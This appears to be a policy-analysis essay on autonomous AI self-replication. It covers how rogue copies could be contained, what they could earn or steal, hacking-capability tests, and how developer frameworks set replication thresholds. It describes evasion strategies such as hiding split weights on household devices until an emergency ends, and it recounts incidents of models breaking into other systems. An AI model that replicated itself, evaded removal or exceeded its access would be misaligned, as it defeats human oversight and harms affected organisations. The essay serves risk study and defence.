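*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of expected deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This matches the top tier of China's disaster plan and the definition in a California law. Waiting for that threshold before removing replicas would be too late, because a population could go through most of its growth before it had done a billion dollars' worth of harm, and the easiest measures work best at the start.

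Identifying the source of an attack also takes time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They did not learn until the second turn, about one game week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and attribution emerged as a key need for the international response. At a 3-day doubling time, the number of copies grows about fivefold in a week. The delay was written into the scenario, not measured, but the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement suggest that it is plausible.

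*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest containment plan, sorting measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network. Class 2 means cutting off power and industrial production, which would probably hurt billions of people through failures in medicine, food and water, and Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether. In 2024, one faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, as Ortutay recalls. That event was much smaller than a Class 1 shutdown, but it gives some sense of the disruption even Class 1 would cause.

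Gruetzemacher's scheme has a category for populations of fairly unsophisticated replicating agents spread across clouds and consumer devices. These populations are hard to contain because Class 1 measures are designed for systems that depend on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and copies on household devices might not depend on it. A system that has only just escaped is easier to contain because, for a short time, it still depends on computers that defenders can identify.

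Gruetzemacher argues that containment is not enough, because if authorities reconnect the networks while copies remain, they face roughly the same problem as before. One hypothetical system splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that the emergency is over, the program reassembles and restarts the model. Authorities could guard against this by keeping the restrictions in place indefinitely or by replacing the network and computing equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that they would do either unless the damage had been close to existential.

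No known system has done anything like this, and doing so would take careful planning and access to a great many devices. But a forgotten copy on a computer that somebody switches on again a year later would have the same effect without any planning.

### Suppression and eradication

Suppression looks achievable against systems like those described in the 2026 tests. They need scarce hardware, move large files and make frequent mistakes, and cloud companies control much of the hardware that would suit them best. On rented or data-centre machines, defenders could realistically aim to keep the average life of a copy below four days if somebody is looking for copies from early on. That target is much less realistic on household devices, where nobody looks, although copies there would probably also spread more slowly. Better small models would make suppression harder because they would run on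 more machines and make fewer mistakes. A late start would also make it harder, because a defence that could have contained 80,000 copies may fail against 100,000.

Defenders also have to keep suppressing copies indefinitely, because a dormant copy may restart after the emergency. If copies last 2 days on average, that copy will probably leave no successor. If defenders have reduced their efforts and the average has risen to 10 days, it has a better than even chance of founding a new population.

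The irreversibility argument is largely right about eradication. Once the weights are public or have leaked widely, nobody can delete every file. Defenders could perhaps remove every running copy, but they would have no good way to confirm it, since an idle copy gives no sign of its presence. None of Vermeer's options would reliably eradicate the copies, and Gruetzemacher's surest methods mean giving up or rebuilding much of the world's computing infrastructure. Eradication is more likely to succeed if a single system has escaped with the only outside copy of its weights and defenders reach it within days, before it has spread.

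## Judging how much harm surviving copies could do

If defenders can only suppress the copies, some will survive. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that too few people were discussing this threat and that the world was approaching a point of no return. The long argument in the post's comments is still the fullest debate on how much surviving copies would matter.

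### Ngo's objection and the replies

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, took the opposite view. He expected self-sustaining copies to operate at the edge of society while people kept trying to find them and shut them down. To stay important, the copies would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories' models with far less hardware. Spending more on computing power would attract more police attention.

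Meanwhile, people would be deliberately giving millions of other models sensitive work, including research on building better AI. Those models might be no better aligned than the rogue copies, and nobody would be hunting them. Ngo compared worrying about rogue copies to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to invent something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea could cause trouble, but it would fall further behind, and any agreement strong enough to end the race could deal with North Korea too. He made an exception for superintelligent systems, which he thought could survive opposition and would be terrible.

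Events since then fit the second half of his argument. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all involved models that the companies were running themselves. A later assessment by Anthropic adds a fourth incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused in January 2026 during a cybersecurity test on the company's own machines. Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff found it only in August, about seven months later, while preparing transcripts to share with METR. The comparison is uneven, though, because no self-sustaining copies are known to exist that could have caused incidents.

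In one of the main replies, Segerie doubted that governments would react in time, because most uses of AI are beneficial and rules against rogue copies would also burden everyone else. He also pointed out that if the laboratories paused, the copies wouldn't need to match their pace.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, agreed with Ngo that rogue copies were not very threatening on their own. But he thought people might one day need to slow AI development, and rogue systems would make this harder. A company has employees and offices, so a government can find it and make it stop. Greenblatt guessed that powerful AI systems at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to restrain its leading AI companies could also restrain the copies. Greenblatt accepted that this would reduce the risk but thought the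 copies might be considerably harder to stop than the companies.

Hjalmar Wijk, who had proposed the 2023 threshold, thought that shutting down every rogue operation might be difficult even if the systems were only about as capable as people. Many chips are untracked, and a system organised as hundreds of separate groups would be hard to remove completely. But he didn't expect rogue systems to obtain even 5% of the world's AI chips, and he didn't think that survival alone would let them take over or do significant damage.

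Ngo and his critics agree on more than the thread's tone suggests. None of these three replies claims that copies at roughly human level could out-compete the leading laboratories working at full speed. They disagree mainly about what would happen if the laboratories slowed down. A population with 1% of the computing power that a laboratory used for a three-month training run would need 25 years to repeat the run. Better training methods would shorten that, and stealing a newer model's weights would make the run unnecessary, as another commenter pointed out. Without a theft or a long pause by the laboratories, copies trying to improve themselves on scavenged hardware would probably take a long time to become dangerous.

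### What a copy has to earn

A large model commonly takes up a whole server with eight data-centre chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the copy has to earn $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year, just to keep running. Smaller models cost much less to run, and the largest could cost far more.

| What the copy runs | Chips | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, at the prices Palisade gave | 1 | $1–2 | $9,000–18,000 |
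| A model that fills one eight-chip server | 8 | $16 | $140,000 |
| A model with 5 terabytes of weights (Greenblatt's estimate of the hardware) | 64–96 | $128–192 | $1.1–1.7 million |
| A model with 10 terabytes of weights (Wijk's estimate of the hardware) | 160 | $320 | $2.8 million |

Greenblatt and Wijk made their estimates quickly in 2024, for large, hypothetical future models. The rents in the last two rows assume the same $2 per chip.

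One copy of the weights can run many agents, because a server processes many streams of text at once. Wijk thought his 160 chips might produce about 15,000 tokens a second. That would be enough to run 300 agents at 50 tokens a second each, and each agent would have to earn only about $1 an hour. Counting copies can therefore badly understate how much work they do.

It is uncertain whether a system could earn the rent honestly. The eight-chip copy would need about 70 jobs a year at $2,000 each, the price of the web design task Wijk suggested as a test. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Models have improved a lot since then, so the shop is weak evidence about current ones. But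 it illustrates that a business can fail because its manager is easy to fool, even if the manager is good at the individual tasks, and strangers on the internet would be less friendly than Anthropic's staff.

A copy also needs a surplus before it can pay for another. Suppose it must save a month's rent, $11,520, before starting a second server. This takes 300 days if it earns 10% more than its upkeep, or 30 days if it earns twice its upkeep. A population that covers its own costs would probably grow slowly compared with the worms in the 2026 tests, and each new server would add another account that a cloud company could close.

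Competition might remove any surplus a rogue copy could earn. One commenter on Segerie's post argued that businesses would run the same kinds of agent under human control well before any agent could survive alone. These businesses would push up the price of chips and push down the price of the work until little profit remained. They would also have bank accounts, contracts and customers who trusted them. If this is right, a rogue copy could pay its rent honestly only if it were unusually good at something, and other copies would have to turn to crime or steal hardware to run on.

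Running many copies would take conspicuous amounts of money. If each copy needs an eight-chip server, a thousand copies would cost $140 million a year and a million would cost $140 billion. A population of copies that made $1 billion a year from cybercrime would be a very large criminal enterprise, and it could rent about 7,000 servers.

### What stolen hardware can do

Copies that run on stolen hardware pay no rent, but the owners of data-centre chips are likely to notice the theft, and the cheap television boxes that hardly anyone monitors are very slow.

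The cluster of 15 boxes that Zhou and Freeman put together ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens (roughly 25,000 words) a day. An agent uses most of its tokens on planning, writing commands and recovering from mistakes, so comparatively few go into work a customer would pay for. If a small programming job took 300,000 tokens, the cluster would need nine days. If it only wrote 300-word emails, it could finish about 80 a day. At the rates in Wijk's estimate, a far larger model on rented chips could produce as many tokens as the cluster does in a day for about 20 cents.

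The cluster would also stop whenever one of the boxes holding part of the model went offline. If each box were online 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online together only 74% of the time. Spare boxes would help, but they would mean running and coordinating more machines.

Adding clusters increases total output but doesn't make each cluster faster. To match Wijk's 15,000 tokens a second, a population would need about 38,000 clusters, or nearly 580,000 boxes, running a much weaker model. The population could handle many short tasks in parallel, but a long task in which each step depended on the last would still take weeks.

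However, a model's slow speed limits skilled work far more than it limits vandalism. Criminals have long used hijacked devices to flood websites with traffic, which requires only ordinary software. A slow model might be needed only to work out how to get into an unfamiliar device, after which a simple program could do the rest.

### Large numbers, long running times and selection

Running many copies helps most with tasks where attempts usually fail but occasionally succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. More attempts don't help if the model can't do the task at all. Copies of the same weights also tend to make the same mistakes, so real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes.

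Low-skill fraud suits these conditions. Suppose one person in 2,000 can be talked into sending $500, and each conversation takes 5,000 tokens. The copies would need 10 million tokens per victim, which would cost about $60 to generate on Wijk's hypothetical servers and take almost 300 days on the television cluster. The computing cost is therefore a minor obstacle with rented chips. But to keep those servers busy, the system would have to start about 260,000 conversations a day, and email companies, phone networks and banks would see a lot of that activity. The system would run short of working accounts long before computing power limited the fraud.

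A system that survives for years can also wait for a newly published flaw or a neglected server, if it can keep getting hardware to run on. Meanwhile, defenders learn and can use the better models that laboratories release. A copy that still had only its 2026 abilities in 2029 would face security tools built with 2029 models, although many old machines would still be running without them.

Segerie's longer-term worry was that selection would favor copies that resisted removal, so over many generations the population would become better at surviving and perhaps more inclined to seek resources. He mentioned a simulation of evolution in which organisms learned to play dead to avoid elimination. Ngo considered this argument fairly weak because evolution is much slower than deliberate design. Segerie accepted the point about speed but added that developers of open-source tools would keep finding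 ways to make models smaller and easier to run, and rogue copies could use their work.

Selection requires differences that copies pass on. Identical weights don't provide any, so the differences would have to come from scaffolds, retraining or notes left for later copies. Notes already improved installation rates in Anthropic's tests, so some inherited change is plausible. It's less clear which behaviour selection would favour. Many people would have a reason to remove a copy that holds a hospital to ransom, but a copy that uses a little of a forgotten computer's spare capacity may last for years. Selection for persistence could easily produce copies that take few resources and go unnoticed. They would be hard to eradicate, but fairly harmless unless something later led them to cause more damage.

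### How hacking ability changes the answer

Ngo's objection applied to systems around human level, and he noted that the more plausible routes to disaster involved expert or superhuman hacking. The first results for models that may be near that level in at least one respect appeared in December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The accompanying paper, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the network had been through a security design review and that its builders had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find one themselves.

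GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Its median run cost $168.

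The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. OpenAI hosts both models, so it could have ended any run. The test measured their ability to break in and did not include any attempt to copy the weights or keep a replica running.

Even so, the result changes the estimates above. An eight-chip copy spends $168 on rent every ten and a half hours. If a stolen model had this ability and only one in a hundred attempts against real companies paid off, each success would cost about $17,000, and a large theft or ransom could easily bring in more than that. The model could also take over company servers with good chips, which are far better machines than television boxes. A population of copies that could barely cover its rent might earn comfortably more than it needs once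 the model reaches the next level of ability.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from challenges on real software and hardware, in four grades of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade, called Elite, which suggests where the limits still were. This matters for the argument about numbers of copies, because extra copies help with a challenge that a model solves one time in three but may not help with one it never solves.

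Nobody can currently download a GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best hosted ones on cyber tasks in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. If a lag of about six months held, open-weight models might match the December result around the middle of 2027. The institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps by hosted ones. A model that matched that result would probably need a large server at first, so it would not immediately spread across household devices.

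Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and unlike surviving copies, they don't have to steal their hardware. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. It's unclear whether they will. A security consultant who joined the debate in 2026 estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a moderately skilled, targeted attack for more than a few weeks. The consultant mostly meets companies that are already in trouble, and tried to allow for that. If the estimate is roughly right, copies could do serious damage without matching the best models, because many of their targets still haven't fixed old flaws.

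### Four outcomes

People who call surviving copies "dangerous" may have very different outcomes in mind, and replication alone gets a system only part of the way to any of them.

| Outcome | What it might look like | What it requires beyond replication |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Slow devices, spam, higher electricity bills, repeated clean-ups | A supply of weakly protected machines that few people look after |
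| Costly crime | Ransomware, large frauds, long outages at companies or hospitals | Skill at breaking in or deceiving people, and a way to collect and spend money if the aim is profit |
| Lasting loss of control | Copies still running years later despite organised attempts to remove them | Continued access to hardware, adaptation to new defences, and copies replacing themselves at least as fast as people remove them |
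| Catastrophe | Mass deaths, or AI systems permanently taking power from people | Expert ability in something like weapons design or attacks on vital infrastructure, or enough self-improvement to acquire it; the means to act in the physical world; and an aim or instruction to cause such harm |

Copies that survive longer do not necessarily do more harm. A population can persist for years and remain a nuisance, as Conficker largely did after its operators lost interest, while a burst of ransomware can be ruinous even if defenders remove every copy within a week.

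The 2026 tests have already shown, separately, most of the abilities a surviving copy would need to be a nuisance, though no single small model has yet combined them on real devices. Nuisance can also turn into crime almost by accident. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package in one of the July incidents, one of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Axios reports that the code stole credentials and reached more of that company's infrastructure. The model believed it was in a simulation and had no plan to attack a security firm.

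Of the possible outcomes, costly crime depends most on the recent gains in hacking. Segerie thought that a destructive rogue agent that nobody could shut down would kill people without threatening humanity as a whole. Ngo replied that some deaths and a good deal of annoyance would be tiny beside the benefits of AI. That may be true, but if better security or a delayed release would prevent the deaths, a developer should weigh them against the drawbacks of that precaution, which are far smaller than the benefits of AI as a whole.

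Whether surviving copies cause a lasting loss of control depends largely on whether people keep trying to remove them. One participant in the 2024 thread put the chance of a determined response at only about 60%. The commenter knew of no country that banned autonomous AI systems that otherwise obeyed the law, and a population of copies that behaved like a collection of small companies might never provoke a crackdown. A sceptic writing in 2026 forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing power used for inference. That forecast assumes that the leading companies secure their own systems and are free to use their best models in defence. Even within that limit, a great many copies could run, so the forecast counts against takeover much more than against persistence.

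Catastrophe is the hardest outcome to reach from replication alone. Wijk thought it would take significant further capabilities, many more resources, or systems that people had already deployed aggressively in important parts of the military. The third possibility is close to Ngo's own concern, since people would have deliberately put the model in that position and it might never need to copy itself.

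A stolen model with the expert skills in the table would be dangerous even if it couldn't replicate. Replication adds the most danger when a model has a small chance of succeeding at something terrible on each attempt, because surviving copies can keep trying for as long as they have hardware.

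## Deciding whether replication should be a threshold and what it should trigger

A developer sets a capability threshold so that a test result will change what it does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) specifies each threshold in advance. This matters because a company with a finished model and waiting customers is in a bad position to decide how much danger is acceptable.

A threshold is worth having if it meets four conditions. Reaching it should mark a real change in what safeguards can do. Evaluators should be able to measure whether a model has reached it. A model should reach the threshold before becoming capable of serious harm, early enough for people to act. And people should have a useful way to respond at that point.

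Replication has three main rivals for the job: loss of custody of the weights, offensive cyber ability, and the ability to automate AI research.

| Candidate | Changes what safeguards can do? | Measurable? | Comes before serious harm? | Useful response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) | Yes, if copies can outlast their operator | Copying, yes; earning and surviving, hardly | Probably before catastrophe, perhaps not before costly crime | Yes, while the weights are still in custody |
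| Loss of custody | Yes, more than anything else for the developer | Yes, but often discovered late | Depends on the model | Very little |
| Offensive cyber ability | Yes, the model can attack the safeguards themselves | Yes, better than the others | Only if the developer sets the level low enough | Yes |
| Ability to automate AI research | Indirectly, because tests go out of date faster | Increasingly a matter of judgment | Probably | Yes |

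### Replication and its rivals

Replication meets the first test less well than the original argument suggests, because the developer's safeguards stop applying when the developer no longer has custody of the system. ARA removes a different protection, the chance to stop the system by pressuring whoever runs it.

An ARA threshold may also come too late. Models had broken into other companies' systems by July 2026, before anyone had shown a model paying for its own compute, so a developer who waited for ARA would have been warned only after models could already hack.

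Loss of custody over a model's weights is a poor trigger because any response would come too late to prevent it. The exception is a planned release of the weights, since the developer knows the date on which it will lose custody and can make the release depend on a test.

Offensive cyber ability is the strongest rival to replication as a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cyber ability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI worries about the High level partly because a model with these skills might get past the company's isolation and monitoring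 if it could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. This could happen while the weights were still on OpenAI's machines.

OpenAI has already used this threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time one of its models had reached that level. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company applied its strictest security to work on Astra and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

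The attack on Hugging Face also prompted these steps, so the threshold was only partly responsible for them. OpenAI also didn't simply follow its written rule, which was to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training went ahead in August in environments that met the new security requirements, while much other work waited. That may have been a reasonable reading of the rule, but it suggests that companies have plenty of room to interpret even a measurable threshold with a written consequence.

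Cyber ability is awkward to restrict because defenders want it, a problem that replication mostly lacks. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no cyber threshold and promised further investigation, partly because defensive uses of the same skills might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. Probably few customers need a model that resists being switched off.

The ability to automate AI research is harder to measure. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a lower level, at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one, at which it dramatically sped up progress. Anthropic defined the higher level using effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in how well developers use it. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. A model would reach the higher level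 if growth rose to roughly 1,000-fold in a year, or about two years' growth at the earlier rate.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. That April it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which makes a large difference to how the rule is applied. This threshold also has little to do with deployment safeguards for customers. The model would be doing research inside the company, where account bans are irrelevant, and faster progress would make test results outdated sooner.

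Still, of these capabilities, only replication indicates what happens after a developer loses custody of a model. A developer could reasonably use cyber ability as the earlier warning and autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to judge how bad a leak would be.

### A benchmark for danger or a danger in itself

Much of the disagreement about this threshold comes from two different ideas of its purpose. Ngo, who doubted that rogue copies could keep up with the leading laboratories, wrote in 2024 that ARA had begun mainly as a benchmark that roughly tracked other dangers but was more concrete and easier to measure. According to Ngo, people then started treating it as a threat in its own right, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, regretted how far this had gone. This account is second-hand, but it fits ARC Evals' 2023 presentation of a model's inability to replicate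 as a simple argument that the model was safe.

Greenblatt thought Ngo had understated the benchmark's value. A system that can't rent a server, install software and cope with setbacks probably can't do much direct damage by itself, so ruling out ARA mostly rules out that kind of danger. Greenblatt also thought that a system with ARA would need only moderate skill at improving itself before the situation looked reasonably scary, and that evaluators would struggle to rule out such improvement because it could happen in many ways.

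Ngo accepted that a model incapable of ARA was mostly safe in this sense, but only because ARA was such a low bar. Most people could manage to buy computing power, whereas the more plausible disasters required expert-level hacking or better. Greenblatt thought ARA required the skills of a decent software engineer, and Ngo conceded that this was probably right. Even so, a model that can pay for its own computing power may be considerably less capable than one that could cause a catastrophe.

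The benchmark also misses harm that a model does using access its developer gave it. Wijk argued that an AI's clear lack of the security skills to avoid being shut down was fairly strong evidence that it posed no threat. Another participant replied that the AI might still do serious harm with the access it already had from its developer. Wijk agreed and narrowed the claim to rogue systems operating independently. The incidents of July 2026 support that objection, since the models involved broke into other companies' systems without having to sustain themselves. A person can also misuse a model that fails every ARA task, if the model knows enough about pathogens.

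So a benchmark of this kind is informative mainly when a model fails it, because a pass only removes the reassurance that a failure would give about one large class of dangers. It makes sense to set the benchmark low and retire it once most new models pass. A threshold for the threat itself would have to be much higher, near the point where copies could survive opposition, and would call for measures aimed at the copies. A developer that uses one threshold for both purposes will either raise the alarm years early or recognize the threat too late.

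### Official uses

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a red line against any AI system being able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In May, governments meeting in Seoul listed autonomous replication and adaptation without human approval among the abilities that could pose severe risks. Neither statement was binding. Open-weight models have since copied themselves across several machines with no help after the first prompt, which crosses the Beijing line if it is taken literally.

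The two developers that had written replication into their policies later reduced its role. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made ARA a trigger for ASL-3, the next level of safeguards above the one its models then had. In October 2024 it turned the trigger into a checkpoint, at which it would run more tests and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. A model reached the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In April 2025 OpenAI moved ARA from a tracked category, which can hold up a release, to a research category, which can't by itself.

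Anthropic explained the 2024 change in the policy's changelog. It had adopted the trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3. This is close to Ngo's point about a low bar. The explanation leaves open whether a higher level of ARA would require ASL-3. The 2025 policy still described the danger of systems that earn their own revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in operations that are hard to shut down.

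OpenAI's stated reason was that the threat models for ARA were not yet mature enough. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The risk from ARA is arguably new, and it may be impossible to remedy because copies are hard to eradicate. But OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A population of copies that stole $1 billion a year would fall short of the financial threshold by a factor of at least a hundred.

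OpenAI's definition narrows the category further, because it covers only harm that a system does without using abilities from the tracked categories. A rogue system that sustained itself by expert hacking would therefore count under cybersecurity. This makes some sense, since a threshold for hacking would catch that system earlier, but nobody would then be responsible for asking how long its copies could survive.

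The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change and thought it very clearly untrue that the threat was immature, given how fast autonomy was improving and the RepliBench results from that same week. The 2026 tests support this view on copying, but they support it less for the rest of ARA, where OpenAI's complaint about measurement is still reasonable.

The law treats the matter as one of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI assesses four categories of risk and places a model's evasion of its developer's or user's controls under "loss of control". The categories cover risks of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. One example in the highest of the three tiers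 for loss of control is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is very close to ARA. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

This is OpenAI's interpretation of its duties, and a regulator might read them differently. On that interpretation, a developer has to assess, reduce and in some cases report the risk of a model evading control, which might happen through copying. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company policies served as a foundation for these laws. Yet the laws still cover a danger that the companies now treat as secondary in their own policies.

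### What has to be ready beforehand

The safety measures that matter for replication work only if they are already in place when the weights get out. Developers therefore can't wait a few weeks after a bad test result to add them, though they can do so with most other measures without much harm.

Security for the weights comes first. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard aims to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees from stealing them, and the company expected it to occupy 5–10% of its staff. In 2024 it planned controls such as temporary access that needs more than one person's approval, and fake weights left as bait for intruders. The standard doesn't aim to stop states that specifically target the company, or insiders with regular access to the weights. These gaps may matter a little less for replication than for weapons research, since a government that steals a model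 has its own reasons to keep it under control, though a disgruntled employee who wants to set a model free has no such reasons.

The system itself could also take the weights. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, objects that the new policy dealt only with security, while the earlier one dealt with "containment", which covers a model copying itself out as well as theft by people. It concedes, though, that the old policy hardly required containment at ASL-3. The objection looks stronger after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Security measures designed to keep intruders out don't necessarily stop a system that is already inside and has a legitimate reason to run code there.

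OpenAI's experience afterwards shows why this work has to be done before the test result. The company had to separate risky work from the internet, remove shared services and reduce standing permissions. About a month after the attack, much of its research on Astra had still not moved to the new environments. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If Astra had been capable of ARA in July, the company would have been building its defences while the model it needed to contain was running.

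Tests also need a margin, because a model may improve after evaluators finish testing it. Anthropic's 2025 policy considered the possibility that a thief could steal a model and spend months improving it with widely available techniques. The policy's first version had called for a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the threshold. If effective compute keeps growing 35-fold a year, developers use up a sixfold buffer in about six months (ln 6 ÷ ln 35 ≈ 0.5 years). Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer and could not confidently predict one with its techniques, so it dropped the sixfold figure.

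Without a reliable number, a developer can shift the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI did this with Astra when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical ability, 25 days before it confirmed that the model had it. Some harmless models will get expensive security as a result. That seems justified for replication, because a developer can relax security later but can't recall the copies a model has made of itself.

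Developers have made the least progress on agreements with outsiders. Anthropic promised in 2025 to write and rehearse procedures for a security incident involving the weights, and OpenAI has a response plan that covers reports to the authorities. A cloud company that gets a call about a runaway model also has to know whether the caller is genuine, what evidence justifies switching off a paying customer, and how to recognise the model. A fingerprint of the model file identifies only exact copies, so the developer would need to supply a test of the model's behaviour too. If these questions aren't settled beforehand, the copies will keep spreading while people work out the answers.

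Such an agreement could be modeled on OpenAI's internal rule. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A cloud provider's version could allow more time and compensate customers cut off by mistake. In October 2026, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to require companies that host models, as well as those that develop them, to secure the systems they control. A legal duty would help with the small hosting firms that have no reason to sign a voluntary agreement.

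### The decision for three models

Suppose a hosted model can install a copy of itself but can't keep the copy running. Evaluators gave it a good scaffold and many attempts, removed its refusals, and found that it lost money on every job and stopped trying when a provider closed its account. The developer can release this model without any precautions aimed at replication, because a leaked copy will need a person to keep it running. The developer still needs strong security if the model has other dangerous abilities, and it should start on the preparations above because the next model may pass the evaluation.

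The result also needs an expiry date. Anthropic's 2025 policy required full retesting after a fourfold rise in effective compute on relevant tests, or after six months of improvements in scaffolds and similar techniques. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, it rises fourfold in less than five months. A developer should retest sooner if someone publishes a much better scaffold, and should treat a model with a borderline result as capable of replicating autonomously.

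Suppose a hosted model passes a test of autonomous replication. In realistic trials, it earns more than its upkeep, moves to new providers when old ones shut it out, and sets up working replicas. Withdrawing it from customers would barely reduce the chance of a runaway copy if the weights stayed on the same poorly guarded servers. Customers never receive the weights, and filters and account bans work on this model as well as on any other.

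The result should trigger protection of the weights, including protection from the model itself. The developer should keep the model away from machines that store its weights, limit its access to money and cloud accounts, and watch its work inside the company at least as closely as its work for customers. Anthropic's 2025 policy offers a precedent. Its lower threshold for automated research required ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from a model with misaligned goals were acceptable, but it did not require the ASL-3 deployment standard. If the security isn't ready, the same policy offers stopgaps such as moving the weights to an isolated network, pausing the training of models at least as capable, and, as a last resort, deleting the weights. If the protection is in place, the developer can keep selling access. It should not give the weights to a partner that can't match its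 security, and it should warn the cloud companies and authorities on its list that such a model exists.

For an open-weight model with the same abilities, the developer's only real decision is whether to release the weights. OpenAI's framework says that releasing weights can require a new assessment. Anthropic noted that safeguards against misuse might be impossible to validate once weights are public, because users can probably remove the safeguards easily. A developer that finds ARA capabilities before release should keep the model hosted. Delaying release is the next best choice, but it only helps if device makers use the time to fix the security flaws the model exploited in tests.

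The developer may object that holding back would achieve nothing because a rival has already published something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for this. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to another company's release, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The objection is weaker for replication than for most dangers, because a small improvement can determine whether copies spread. If each copy of the published model produces 0.9 successors on average before somebody removes it, the copies die out. A new model that is only slightly better at finding work or hardware might produce 1.1, and its copies would spread. The developer has to compare how many successors each model's copies produce, and general benchmark scores are a poor substitute.

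If the weights are already public when someone discovers that the model can replicate, the threshold can no longer trigger any measure that depends on the developer controlling the weights. The developer can still publish the test results, help cloud companies recognise the model, and ask the sites that host the weights to remove them. Removal would at least slow some copies. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on, without anyone suggesting it.
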